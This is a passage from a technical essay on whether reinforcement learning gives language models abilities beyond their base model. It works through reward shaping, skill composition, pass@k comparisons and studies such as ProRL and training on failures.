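| 15 | 10.5 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 31% |
| 20 | 13 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 31% |

After 20 updates, half of all completions contain more than 13 re-checks. The starting model would need about 10²³ samples to produce one such completion. Yet no update depended on an unusual sample. At every stage, about 95% of completions were within two standard deviations of the current mean, and almost a third of them already had more re-checks than the mean after the next update.

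This is possible because the trainer samples from the updated policy each time. Huang and colleagues contrast policy optimisation with best-of-N sampling, which draws every completion from the base model and keeps the best. If each of the 20 updates uses 512 completions, the run samples 10,240 in all. The best of 10,240 completions from the starting model would contain about 7 re-checks on average, while the trained policy averages 13. For the same reason, the current policy's coverage determines which behaviours training can find next, and the base model's coverage matters mainly at the beginning. Coverage can worsen during training even while average reward rises.

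The starting model's practical support therefore doesn't limit where a run can end up. But the example depends on two conditions that may not hold. First, each additional re-check has to earn more reward. If the reward were 1 for completions with at least 13 re-checks and 0 for all others, the model would never earn a reward to learn from. Second, the model has to extrapolate, so that the same change in the weights that takes it from 3 re-checks to 4 also takes it from 12 to 13. A real model might start repeating itself or reach its length limit long before that.

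The mean also needs enough spread to keep rising. A narrower spread slows progress in two ways, because the gradient equals the variance and the mean moves by the variance for each unit added to $\theta$. If something else in training shrank the standard deviation by 10% at each update, the mean would stall about 1.5 above its starting value. The starting model already exceeds that level in about one completion in 14, so this run would only make a fairly common behaviour more common.

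Whether the spread shrinks depends partly on the algorithm. Decugis and colleagues trained models with different balances between rewarding successes and penalising failures. Token choices became more predictable with extra weight on successes and more random with extra weight on failures. But more random token choices did not mean more varied solutions, so developers can't use this measure to judge how much the behaviour that matters still varies.

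### Partial credit and all-or-nothing rewards

The re-checking example works because every small improvement earns something. To see how much this matters, suppose a completion has to meet ten independent requirements, and the starting model meets each with probability 0.1. It meets all ten with probability 10⁻¹⁰. An all-or-nothing reward pays 1 for meeting all ten and nothing otherwise, while partial credit pays 0.1 for each. If each requirement has its own logit, the growth equations give:

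| | All-or-nothing | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a completion earns anything | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |
| Initial gradient for each logit | 9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.009 |
| Time until the model meets each requirement half the time | about 1.3 billion | about 130 |

Once the model meets each requirement half the time, it meets all ten in about one completion in a thousand. An all-or-nothing reward can then work too, because about one in 64 groups of 16 completions contains a full success. Partial credit has made a completion that was too rare to sample in practice roughly as likely as the one in the earlier one-logit example.

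*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports this pattern in an experiment on families of programming problems for which none of the reference model's sampled programs passed every test. Training with a reward for the share of tests passed made progress and then levelled off. The experimenters then switched to a reward for passing all the tests. After a period of exploration, performance jumped, and the trained model ended nearly 100 percentage points above the reference model on pass@k. The jump looks like the end of the plateau in the growth equation, although a one-logit model can't show what the network learned just before the jump.

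Rewarding partial success doesn't always lead to full success. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write Q, a terse programming language for financial databases that is rare in public code. The model had already received further pretraining on Q text, but only 3.1% of its test programs were valid Q and none passed all five tests. In GRPO training, each program earned a reward proportional to the number of tests it passed, with a bonus for passing all of them.

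| | Valid Q | Tests passed | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GRPO | 89.1% | 27.3% | 5.0% |
| GRPO with temporary demonstrations | 80.9% | 43.0% | 26.3% |

Plain GRPO mostly taught the model to write valid programs. A program must be valid to pass any test, but most of these still failed at least one. In the runs on the last line, the trainer began by placing two worked examples before half of the prompts, then gradually phased them out. The model solved five times as many problems, even though it received no examples at test time. As with the hints, improving the samples early in training had a lasting effect.

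These results also show that treating requirements as independent, as the ten-requirement example does, can make full success look much rarer than it is. If the five tests were independent and the model passed each 27.3% of the time, only 0.15% of its programs would pass all five, but 5% did. Tests of one program tend to pass or fail together because a correct method passes them all. Assuming independence can also make partial credit look more useful than it is, since a program that passes two tests by always returning the same value is no closer to a correct method.

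### The base-model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove general results, under strict assumptions, about how the amount of training needed depends on the base model. Each prompt has exactly one right response, made of $N$ tokens from a vocabulary of $k$. The model computes each token's logit as a weighted sum of features, and training changes only the weights. Some setting of the weights must also separate the right next token from every other by a fixed margin $\gamma$, at every position and for every prompt, provided that the earlier tokens are right.

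With an outcome reward, the model earns 1 for the exact response and 0 for anything else. On prompts where the base model gives the right response a probability of at least $\alpha$, a variant of policy-gradient training can bring the error down to $\varepsilon$ with a number of reward checks of order

$$\frac{1/\alpha + 1/\varepsilon}{\gamma^2}$$

up to logarithmic factors. The $1/\alpha$ is the waiting time from the one-logit model, now in a setting where all prompts share the same weights. The training variant differs slightly from ordinary practice, because it draws some of its samples from the base model and some completely at random.

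The number of reward checks needed for a whole set of prompts depends on the hardest prompts that training has to get right. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the likelihood quantile to measure this difficulty. If prompts are ranked by the probability that the base model gives to the right response, the 5% quantile is the probability below which 5% of prompts fall. Bringing the overall error below 5% takes a number of reward checks that grows roughly as the inverse of this probability. If the base model does no better than chance on the hardest prompts, that number is of order $k^N$, which is exponential in the response length $N$.

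They call this dependence a barrier of the base model and support it with two lower bounds. The first shows that for some base models and features, no method that learns from outcome rewards can do substantially better. The second shows that a modest amount of pretraining may not give every right response enough probability for reinforcement to amplify. In the worst case, a model with too few labelled examples to reach error $\varepsilon$ by supervised training also has a likelihood quantile at $\varepsilon$ no better than chance. With substantially more examples, supervised training would already have reached that error without reinforcement.

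A process reward avoids this exponential search because the trainer can check after each token whether the response is still right so far. The trainer can try different tokens in the first position until one passes, keep it, and move on to the second. Suppose that $N$ and $k$ are both 10 and the base model chooses at random. With an outcome reward, the trainer has to find one response among 10¹⁰, whereas searching one position at a time takes on the order of $N \times k = 100$ checks, ignoring logarithmic factors. The base model only needs a reasonable chance of producing the right next token after a correct beginning. This assumes that the checker is accurate at every step, which is much harder to arrange than an accurate check of the final answer.

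Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also ran ordinary on-policy training on an artificial task with responses of 128 tokens. The prompts fell into 32 clusters, and for four of these the base model gave the right response a probability below 10⁻¹². Outcome rewards never raised the probability for any of the four, while process rewards did. The failure of outcome rewards is unsurprising because the run sampled only about 4 million completions, or 128,000 per cluster. At the starting probability, the chance of even one right response in a given one of these four clusters was about one in eight million. Only learning from the other 28 clusters could have helped, and it could have helped little because prompts in different clusters had almost unrelated features and the clusters shared only the rule by which one token influences the next.

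### What linear models with frozen features leave out

Real problems usually have an enormous number of correct completions, so the expected number of samples needed to find one grows exponentially with length only if their total probability shrinks exponentially with length. Many tokens in a solution are nearly certain given the preceding tokens. If a 1,000-token solution contains 20 decisions and the model gets each right half the time, its chance of success is about one in a million, far higher than the $k^{-1000}$ chance of guessing every token uniformly from $k$ options.

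Training a real network also changes its features. In the linear model the features are fixed, so success on one prompt doesn't help with another whose features are unrelated. In a transformer, learning to solve easy problems can change how the network represents harder ones, which can raise its chance of solving them before it has ever solved one. Skills the model learned separately may also combine. The worst-case theorems don't rule out such transfer in practice, because they only show that it fails for some features.

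*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies a small transformer that does transfer what it learns from short problems to long ones. It must apply a sequence of operations in the right order. It can already perform each operation, and training adjusts only the attention layer, which selects the next operation. The reward depends only on the final result. Short sequences are learnable from the start, but beyond a certain length the initial gradient is so small that training on long sequences alone would stall, much as in the linear model.

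Training on a mixture of lengths can go differently, because learning the shorter sequences improves the attention layer. Slightly longer sequences then become solvable often enough to give a signal, and learning those helps with the next length. If each length is only a moderate multiple of the one before, the total training time grows polynomially rather than exponentially. If there are large gaps between the lengths, performance plateaus for long periods and then jumps suddenly. As in the re-checking example, the distribution moves in steps, but here each step leads to a longer problem rather than to more of one trait, so the process works even though the reward for each problem is all-or-nothing.

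Huang, Wen and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models to multiply numbers of various lengths. When the training set contained closely spaced lengths, the models progressed steadily from shorter to longer numbers. When it contained only a few widely spaced lengths, performance on the longer numbers stayed flat for a long time, then either jumped or never improved.

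## How reinforced steps combine into behaviour the base model never produced

Training on short multiplications can enable a model to solve longer ones because it uses the same weights for every prompt and at every position. When training reinforces a step in one place, the step usually becomes more probable in similar places, including in texts the model has never written. If several steps become more reliable together, a long solution can become likely enough to sample before the model has ever produced it.

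### Shared weights

A model that worked as a lookup table would show none of this transfer. The table would hold a separate row of token probabilities for every combination of prompt and partial answer. If the model earned a reward for writing "56" after "7 × 8 =", training would raise the probability of "56" in that row and lower the others, since each row has to sum to one. The rows for "8 × 7 =" and for 7 × 8 halfway through a longer problem would not change. Sampled texts almost never repeat beyond the first few tokens of an answer, so training would reach most rows at most once.

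In a network, an update in one context changes the logits in others. Take a simplified model in which the logit of a step in context $c$ is a weighted sum of features $\phi(c)$, and the only alternative is not to take the step. When the model takes the step in context $c$, the step's logit in another context $c'$ changes by

$$\Delta z(c') = \eta\,A\,(1-p)\;\phi(c)\cdot\phi(c')$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A$ the advantage and $p$ the step's probability in $c$. The last factor measures the similarity of the two contexts' features, on a scale where a context's similarity to itself is 1. If $\eta$ and $A$ are both 1 and $p$ is 10%, the step's logit in $c$ rises by 0.9. In a context with similarity 0.8, it rises by 0.72, which lifts the step's probability there from 5% to 9.8%, although the model sampled nothing in that context. If the similarity is zero, the step's probability there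 does not change, as in the lookup table. If the similarity is −0.3, the probability falls from 5% to 3.9%, so training on one task can make the model worse at another. For small updates to a real network, the formula holds approximately, with the gradients of the two logits in place of the features.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, observed such transfer in Qwen3-4B. They taught the model to simplify logic circuits by removing one gate at a time, then gave it GRPO training with a reward for the right final circuit. A token limit made the harder circuits unsolvable unless the model removed several gates in a single step. Variable names differed between circuits, so no shortcut recurred as the same string. After training, the model used the two shortcuts that the problems required in 20 and 22 test circuits respectively, and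 applied them correctly every time. No training problem had required a third shortcut, replacing "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" with X, but the model applied it correctly in 7 of 9 circuits. That result is slightly weaker evidence than the other two, because the model may have been rewarded for using the third shortcut during training.

### The product rule

A solution with several steps succeeds only if every step does. If the steps are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, all $N$ of them succeed with probability $p^N$. Small improvements to each step therefore multiply:

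| Number of steps | Each step succeeds 30% of the time | Each step succeeds 70% of the time | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% | 2.3-fold |
| 5 | 0.24% | 17% | 69-fold |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 2.8% | about 4,800-fold |

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang and colleagues argue that this arithmetic explains how reinforcement learning makes apparently impossible problems solvable. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves a five-step problem only 0.24% of the time. The problem therefore looks unsolvable, although 128 samples would still have a 27% chance of including at least one success. Rewarding single steps removes the need to wait for these rare complete solutions, because the model already gets each step right far more often.

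The experiment used four invented algebras, which could not have appeared in any model's training data. In one, the elements are moves along a number line, with distances written in letters, so that FWD (ad) combined with BACK (ef) gives BACK (ec), which encodes 3 − 33 = −30. The others use a simplified Enigma machine, knitting instructions that can cancel out, and moves of a Rubik's Cube. Models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families were trained with 100 steps of GRPO on single-operation problems, then tested on problems with two to five operations. Accuracy on problems with $N$ operations fell roughly as $p^N$. Of the problems that a model had never solved in 128 samples before training, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least one in eight after it, and the average success rate on those problems was about 60%.

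Wang and colleagues also measured the accuracy of each step separately and multiplied the results. The correlation between this product and accuracy on the whole problem ranged from 0.69 to 0.96. This fits the product rule but is a weak test of it. The product and whole-problem accuracy both fall as problems get longer, so they would correlate to some extent even if the product predicted poorly among problems of the same length.

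Llama and Gemma models improved most on the operations they had been bad at but lost accuracy on some they had already mastered, while Qwen models lost little. Training maximizes the average reward over all problems, and an update that helps with many problems can raise that average even if it harms performance on a few.

The product rule also assumes that a model performs each step as reliably within a chain as on its own, which is often false. The exact probability of a chain is the product of each step's probability *given the steps before it*. In the algebras, a longer problem only repeats the same operation, and the models could evidently carry a result from one operation to the next. A model that can't do this may do each step well on its own and still fail the whole problem.

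### Composing known functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues wrote 25 short functions that transform a string, for example by removing its vowels or doubling every letter, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model, first learned each function separately through supervised training on its own correct answers. In a second stage, it saw only the functions' names and had to predict the output. The researchers trained three versions of the model in this stage and tested them on combinations of functions that were not in that stage's training data.

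| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near zero |
| Supervised training on correct answers to two-function problems | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

The first version got about 90% of single-function problems right. By the product rule, it should have solved 81% of two-function problems and 73% of three-function ones. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorted the answers to the three-function problems by failure type. In every version without reinforcement learning on two-function problems, over half of the failures ignored the nesting and over a third misread it. After that training, no answer ignored the nesting, and most of the remaining failures were errors in applying a single function. The model had learned to work out the inner function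 first and pass its result outwards, which single-function problems never require.

The gains from reinforcement learning carried over to longer chains of functions and to another task. On five-function problems, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 percentage points with one sample to about 25 with 1,024. The other task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned basic arithmetic steps for the game solved 17% of three-number problems. Reinforcement learning on nested string functions, with none on Countdown, raised this to 35%. A model with the same string training but no preparation for Countdown failed completely.

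It is less clear why the supervised version did so badly on the same problems. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar gap in their own experiments and attribute it to GRPO's comparison of samples within each group. A bad habit that appears in half of the successes and three quarters of the failures loses probability under GRPO, whereas supervised training on the successes copies it along with everything else. This can't be the whole explanation, because supervised training on successes also makes the habit rarer on average if the samples are fresh. Successes contain the habit less often than the model's output as a whole. In Yuan and colleagues' comparison, the supervised run collected an entire dataset before each round and used a learning rate 20 times higher, while the reinforcement-learning run drew new samples for every update. Any of these differences could have contributed to the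 gap.

### Programming tasks and mathematics

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Qwen3-4B-Instruct became able to solve some programming puzzles after a warm-up that gave partial credit. The puzzles belong to a larger set called DELTA and use a made-up language. The program has to accept a coloured tape if the tape contains a given sequence. On a harder family of puzzles, the same warm-up never led the model to a full solution.

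Some kinds of easier puzzles could replace the warm-up. Practice on a pattern-matching family led to near-complete mastery of the target family, but practice on an equally difficult family, which treats the tape as a binary number, did not. As in the similarity formula, an update on one task helped another only if the two had enough in common.

DELTA also tests whether separately learned skills combine. The same model learned to write programs that simulate a bouncing ball with one complication at a time, such as gravity or a moving box. It reached 70% to 85% on these basic versions, and 60% to 70% on unseen combinations, where it had scored almost zero before training. Applying the product rule to the basic scores predicts 49% to 72% for a combination of two skills, so here the model needed no extra practice at combining them.

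Similar experiments in mathematics turned out differently. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often exceeded 69% accuracy on each of two skills after reinforcement learning, but in almost all cases failed on problems that required both. *RL Grokking Recipe* suggests that the results differ because a programmer can merge the code for gravity with the code for a moving box, while a mathematical problem may require a new idea about how two methods fit together.

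### Later replications and failures

Several later experiments repeated Yuan and colleagues' test in other settings, with mixed results. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown. The models then solved puzzles with more numbers and wrote expressions with structures they had not seen in training. They mastered expressions that split into parts of similar size before long nested ones, and they remained unreliable on expressions with most of the nesting on the right.

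*Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary mathematics problems so that the answer to one supplies a number for the next. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of problems reached 69% accuracy on unseen chains of three, compared with 40% when trained on the original, separate problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%.

By contrast, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) report in *Select and Improve* that reinforcement learning extended a model's existing ability to combine steps but didn't create that ability. They used supervised examples to teach a 1.5-billion-parameter model to calculate modulo 11 with unfamiliar symbols for the digits, then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems with three to five linked parts. Accuracy rose substantially if the supervised examples had included two-part problems, but otherwise it didn't rise at all, even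 though the model could solve the parts individually.

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found a similar result with chains of four string functions. Supervised training on compositions reached about 40% accuracy, and reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50%. Reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3%, even with twice as many training tokens.

Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, warn that such tests can overcount steps. Their models write programs that transform coloured grids. Flipping a grid horizontally and then vertically looks like two steps, but it equals a half-turn, which is a single command in their programming language. After they excluded such shortcuts, reinforcement learning on a model that had seen only one-step examples produced no two-step solutions. A model whose supervised training included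 250 genuine two-step examples solved 33.6% of two-step problems in at least one of 64 samples. Reinforcement learning raised that figure by about 2 percentage points, but it made no difference at 256 or more samples and did not improve results on problems with three or four steps.

These results may differ because early successes were more common in some experiments than in others. Yuan and colleagues' model already solved about 5% of three-function problems before reinforcement learning, and they trained it on pairs, the shortest possible chains. Ma and Anand's model and the one in *Compositional Self-Improvement* almost never composed correctly at the start, so training had few or no successes to reinforce. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started reinforcement learning with chains of at least three parts, which would also make early successes rarer. If so, reinforcement learning can spread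 a weak ability to connect steps, but only if that ability first appears often enough to earn rewards.

### How one changed token alters later contexts

Training can also produce new behaviour by changing which texts the model has to continue, because each token it writes becomes part of the context for all later ones. Suppose a base model that has just stated an answer writes "Wait" next once in a thousand times, and training raises this to one in two. The rechecking that follows "Wait" becomes 500 times as common, even if the model continues from that word exactly as it did before.

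If the model then writes "Wait" with the same probability after each revised answer, 3% of its completions contain at least five reconsiderations in a row, compared with one in 10¹⁵ at the old rate. Few documents show anyone changing course five times in one solution, so the model learned little in pretraining about how to continue such a text. Its continuation depends on how it generalises from texts that are only partly similar, and it may continue sensibly or repeat itself. Reinforcement learning corrects the continuation only to the extent that the reward depends on it.

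In the single-function stage, the model practised string functions on inputs of three to ten characters. One function puts double brackets around each character, so a ten-character string becomes 50 characters long. The next function in a chain must then work on a string unlike any the model practised on. This may partly explain why even the best version solved only 27% of three-function problems, when one would expect about 51% from its 64% on two-function problems.

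*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a chain's chance of failure is at most the single-step error rate multiplied by a factor that grows with the length of the chain and with the rarity of its contexts in training. If a model makes mistakes on 0.1% of single-step training problems, and the steps in a ten-step chain look just like those problems, the chain fails at most 1% of the time. But if one kind of context makes up 2% of the steps in chains and only 0.1% of the training problems, the model could fail in that context every time and still have the same training error rate, yet up to 20% of the chains would fail.

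Their experiments show the same weakness. They trained models either on single operations, such as inserting one number into a sorted tree, or on whole sequences of operations. Training on single operations helped little with long runs of insertions, and hardly at all when insertions alternated with deletions. The gap was largest on a task that builds several branches separately and then merges them. All the models were nearly perfect on the individual operations, but the model trained only on those scored almost zero on larger versions of the whole task. Training on whole sequences improved performance on sequences, and largely preserved or improved performance on single operations. Transfer from sequences to single operations is easier because every sequence begins with an ordinary single operation, and a model that gets it wrong will usually fail the sequence.

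He and colleagues also gave a model supervised training on step-by-step solutions written by a program. It did well on problems of the same lengths as those in its training, but much worse on longer ones, where a model trained with reinforcement learning did better. One plausible reason is that the supervised model had learned only from the program's text, while the reinforcement-learning model had practised continuing its own.

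### Whether a new combination is a new behaviour

A behaviour can be absent from the data and have a negligible probability under the base model even though each of its parts is common. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new behaviour, partly because they use "new" differently. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that training refines existing patterns without creating entirely new behaviour, which is close to the view that reinforcement learning only arranges skills the model already had. Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a strategy that solves previously unsolvable problems by combining existing abilities. If newness required new parts, no text would be new, since every text consists of familiar tokens.

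A more interesting version of the objection is that the base model already knew how to combine the parts. The product rule gives a rough check. In the invented algebras, the models practised only single operations, then solved longer problems about as often as the product of their step accuracies predicts. Training made the steps more reliable but apparently taught nothing about chaining them, so the objection has some force there. In the string experiment, 90% accuracy on single functions came with almost no success on combinations of three, and training on pairs taught the missing ability to combine them.

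Abdulsalam and colleagues doubt that even the string experiment settles the matter, because Llama's pretraining data presumably contained vast numbers of nested function calls. Reinforcement learning may therefore have strengthened a pattern the model already had. To rule this out, they pretrained a small model from scratch on data they generated themselves, which consists of chains of single replacements in strings of letters. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the string "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". No training text goes from "bae" to "a" in one step.

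The model then had to reduce long strings to a single letter, and it was rewarded only if its answer was well formed and ended in the right letter. The harder strings needed more ordinary steps than the 256-token limit allowed. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 samples each. During reinforcement learning, the model began to merge steps, and by about the 12,500th iteration valid merged steps outnumbered single ones. The trained model could solve problems from the hardest levels within 16 samples. By the end of training, most of its merged steps reused ones it had found earlier.

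This is a clear example of a kind of behaviour absent from the pretraining data, but it still depended on that data. The model developed far fewer merged steps when the pretraining chains contained a similar share of simplifying steps but rarely several in a row. The base model must also have produced a few valid merged steps before fine-tuning could reinforce them, perhaps as mistakes that happened to be correct.

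A stricter test of novelty is whether a model can find a solution that doesn't come from combining known methods. *DELTA* tests this with bouncing-ball problems whose starting conditions produce a repeating path, and *OMEGA* with mathematical problems that need a different strategy from those in training. In both, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases after reinforcement learning. The *DELTA* result comes from a 4-billion-parameter model after only 300 updates, so it is weak evidence of what larger models or longer training could achieve.

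## Whether reinforcement goes beyond the base model

Since 2025, researchers have argued over whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. Every completion already has some probability under the base model, so the dispute must be about practical support, meaning the behaviours likely enough to appear within a stated number of samples. Those who think training stays within this support offer both an argument and a good deal of evidence, and the evidence is stronger.

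### The argument for confinement

The argument has three premises:

1. The trainer scores only completions that the model has sampled.
2. Samples are finite, so a sufficiently rare behaviour never appears among them.
3. An update makes only sampled completions more probable.

If all three hold, a behaviour outside the base model's practical support never earns a reward and never becomes more common. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) applies this to individual problems, arguing that training has nothing to reinforce when a problem yields no correct sample, even though exactly those problems mark the limit of the model's ability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue more cautiously that most completions that differ greatly from the base model's usual output are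 nonsense and earn a low reward, so training tends to push the policy back towards what the base model already does.

The first premise is true of ordinary runs with an outcome reward, but it is false when the trainer adds outside text, such as hints or worked examples.

The second premise is also true, but it limits only a policy that doesn't change. In the re-checking example, each policy stayed within the practical support of the one before it, yet after 20 updates the policy was far outside the practical support of the first. This gradual shift requires some reward for partial progress. If only the complete behaviour earns reward, the shift never starts, and the argument for confinement holds.

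The third premise is false. Because problems share weights, an update on one affects the model's answers to others. Penalizing a sampled answer also makes unsampled answers more probable, as it did for "56" in the 7 × 8 example.

Training can therefore leave the base model's practical support in principle. How often it does so has to be measured.

### Base models overtake trained models at large k

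Yue and colleagues sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem from base models and from the same models after reinforcement learning. The base models for mathematics had only been pretrained, while those for programming and visual reasoning had also been trained further. The reinforcement-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

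Longer training made this worse. One pretrained 7-billion-parameter model, trained with GRPO on contest problems, had these scores on held-out problems of the same kind:

| Updates | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Average pass@1 can rise while average pass@256 falls if training makes some problems easier and others harder. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems in 1% of attempts, and the trained model solves one in 90% of attempts and the other in 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 1% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from 92% to 51%.

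The trained models also solved few problems that the base models had missed. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 contest, a base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

Some of the base models' successes could be lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On grade-school problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, it had at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25. On AIME, it had at least one sound solution for five of six problems, with a seventh case unclear. They had first removed 12 of the 30 AIME problems because the model could occasionally guess the answer without reasoning, so the AIME check provides little evidence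 about guessing on the full set.

Yue and colleagues tested whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions by measuring the perplexity of those solutions under the base model. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model assigns to each token, so a low value means that the text is predictable to the model. The trained model's solutions were about as predictable to the base model as the more predictable of its own solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model.

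This evidence is weak because it covers only two problems and because perplexity averages over tokens, which hides the few choices that matter. If a 1,000-token solution contains ten choices that the base model would make each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, those choices raise the perplexity by only 7% compared with a solution in which they were certain, but the probability that the base model would make all ten is 10⁻³⁰.

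The size of the training run matters too. A run of 450 updates, with 128 prompts per update and eight completions per prompt, samples each of 2,000 problems about 230 times. If the base model fails a problem 256 times in a row, such a run would probably not produce a correct completion for it, unless training on other problems helped. The result may therefore reflect short training as much as any limit on reinforcement learning. Training with 32 completions per prompt instead of eight raised pass@128 slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

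Other work has found the same crossing. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, and concludes that training finds essentially no new solvable problems. The pass@64 scores match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the drop could be a single problem.

### ProRL, and the balance of gains and losses

The best-known case for expansion is ProRL, a 2025 recipe for much longer reinforcement-learning runs. The paper's title includes the claim that prolonged training "expands reasoning boundaries". ProRL uses GRPO with additions meant to keep the policy exploring: separate upper and lower clipping limits, a filter that removes prompts that give no signal, a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model.

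ProRL started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already had supervised fine-tuning on reasoning text generated by DeepSeek's much larger R1. Its results therefore can't show what reinforcement learning would do to a model that had only been pretrained.

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, compared ProRL's models with this base model question by question. They used up to 8,192 samples per question in mathematics and up to 16,384 on some puzzles, and counted a question as solved if any sample was correct. Of 3,404 questions, the second ProRL model solved 48 that the base model had missed and failed 175 that the base model had solved. Both models solved 2,388, and neither solved 793.

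Chance alone would not produce this imbalance. A question that a model solves once in several thousand samples can easily move in or out of the solved set by chance, but if the two models were equally able, gains and losses would be about equal. Losses also exceeded gains in the other seven comparisons, which covered models from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, though the gap was small in some of them. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, for example, gained 16 questions and lost 23.

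ProRL made answers far more reliable. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, in which no two connected points may share a colour, it solved 96% with one attempt, against 12% for the base model. With 2,048 attempts per puzzle, both models solved all of them. On puzzles that involve counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% with one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model solved 40% and ProRL only 30%.

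On three other puzzle sets, including another kind of graph colouring, the first ProRL model kept its lead up to the largest number of samples tested. Of the second model's 48 newly solved questions, 39 were outside mathematics. A plausible reason is that its base model's earlier training covered mathematics better than unusual puzzles, leaving more room to improve on the puzzles.

Longer training alone doesn't explain ProRL's gains. Wu and colleagues also tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, a different GRPO-style recipe. On olympiad problems, the model had 13 gains and 22 losses after 30 updates, and 5 gains and 61 losses after 300. ProRL trained for longer but also changed several other things, so its results don't isolate the effect of any one change.

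Supervised training on the same problems did not narrow coverage in this way. Starting from the pretrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it maintained or increased the number of solvable problems on all six mathematics benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four. On Minerva, DAPO solved 41% of problems with one attempt and supervised training solved 36%, but with 256 attempts supervised training solved 67% and DAPO solved 55%. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model trained on R1's reasoning text solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Text from outside can show a model solutions that it would rarely or never sample. Under the first premise of the confinement argument, reinforcement learning lacks this advantage.

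### Training on failures alone

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that falling pass@256 scores are poor evidence against new abilities, because most updates in ordinary training are on problems where pass@256 can barely improve. If a model solves a problem in one of eight samples, its success rate is probably around 12.5%, and it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts. Further updates on that problem can raise pass@1 but will barely change pass@256, and they can make the model's answers less varied and harm its performance on other problems.

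To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on problems for which all eight samples were wrong. Since GRPO produces no update from such groups, they gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's average. No update in this run rewarded a correct answer, yet pass@256 rose above the base model's on the two harder benchmarks they report. Training only on problems with more successes lowered pass@256.

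This contradicts the third premise, since all the newly accessible answers came from updates that only penalised sampled answers. It doesn't prove that the model learned to solve problems far beyond its ability. A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has a 66% chance of failing eight attempts in a row, so the training set included many problems it could already solve with a few dozen attempts.

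They then designed a method that gives most weight to problems that the model fails in every sample and ignores those it solves in at least half.

| pass@256 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 78.5% | 80.9% | 53.3% |
| REINFORCE | 68.7% | 72.4% | 50.0% |
| Weighted towards failures | 78.5% | 81.1% | 63.3% |

The weighted method also raised pass@1, from 28.5% to 37.1% on OlympiadBench, so reliability can improve without reducing coverage. The evidence that the method expands coverage is weaker, because the rise on AIME 2025 amounts to three problems out of 30 and the other two scores barely changed.

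Chen and colleagues also tracked individual held-out problems during ordinary training. The final model solved 38 of the 265 problems that the base model had failed in all 256 samples, but failed 152 of the 711 that the base model had solved. They calculate that if a problem's success rate stays the same and two sets of 256 samples contain five successes in total, all five fall in the second set about 3% of the time. Only three of the 38 gains involved five or more successes, and with hundreds of problems, luck might account for those. Of the losses, 32 involved at least five successes, which is too many for luck, so the losses are much better established than the gains.

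### Sharpened sampling and borrowed tokens

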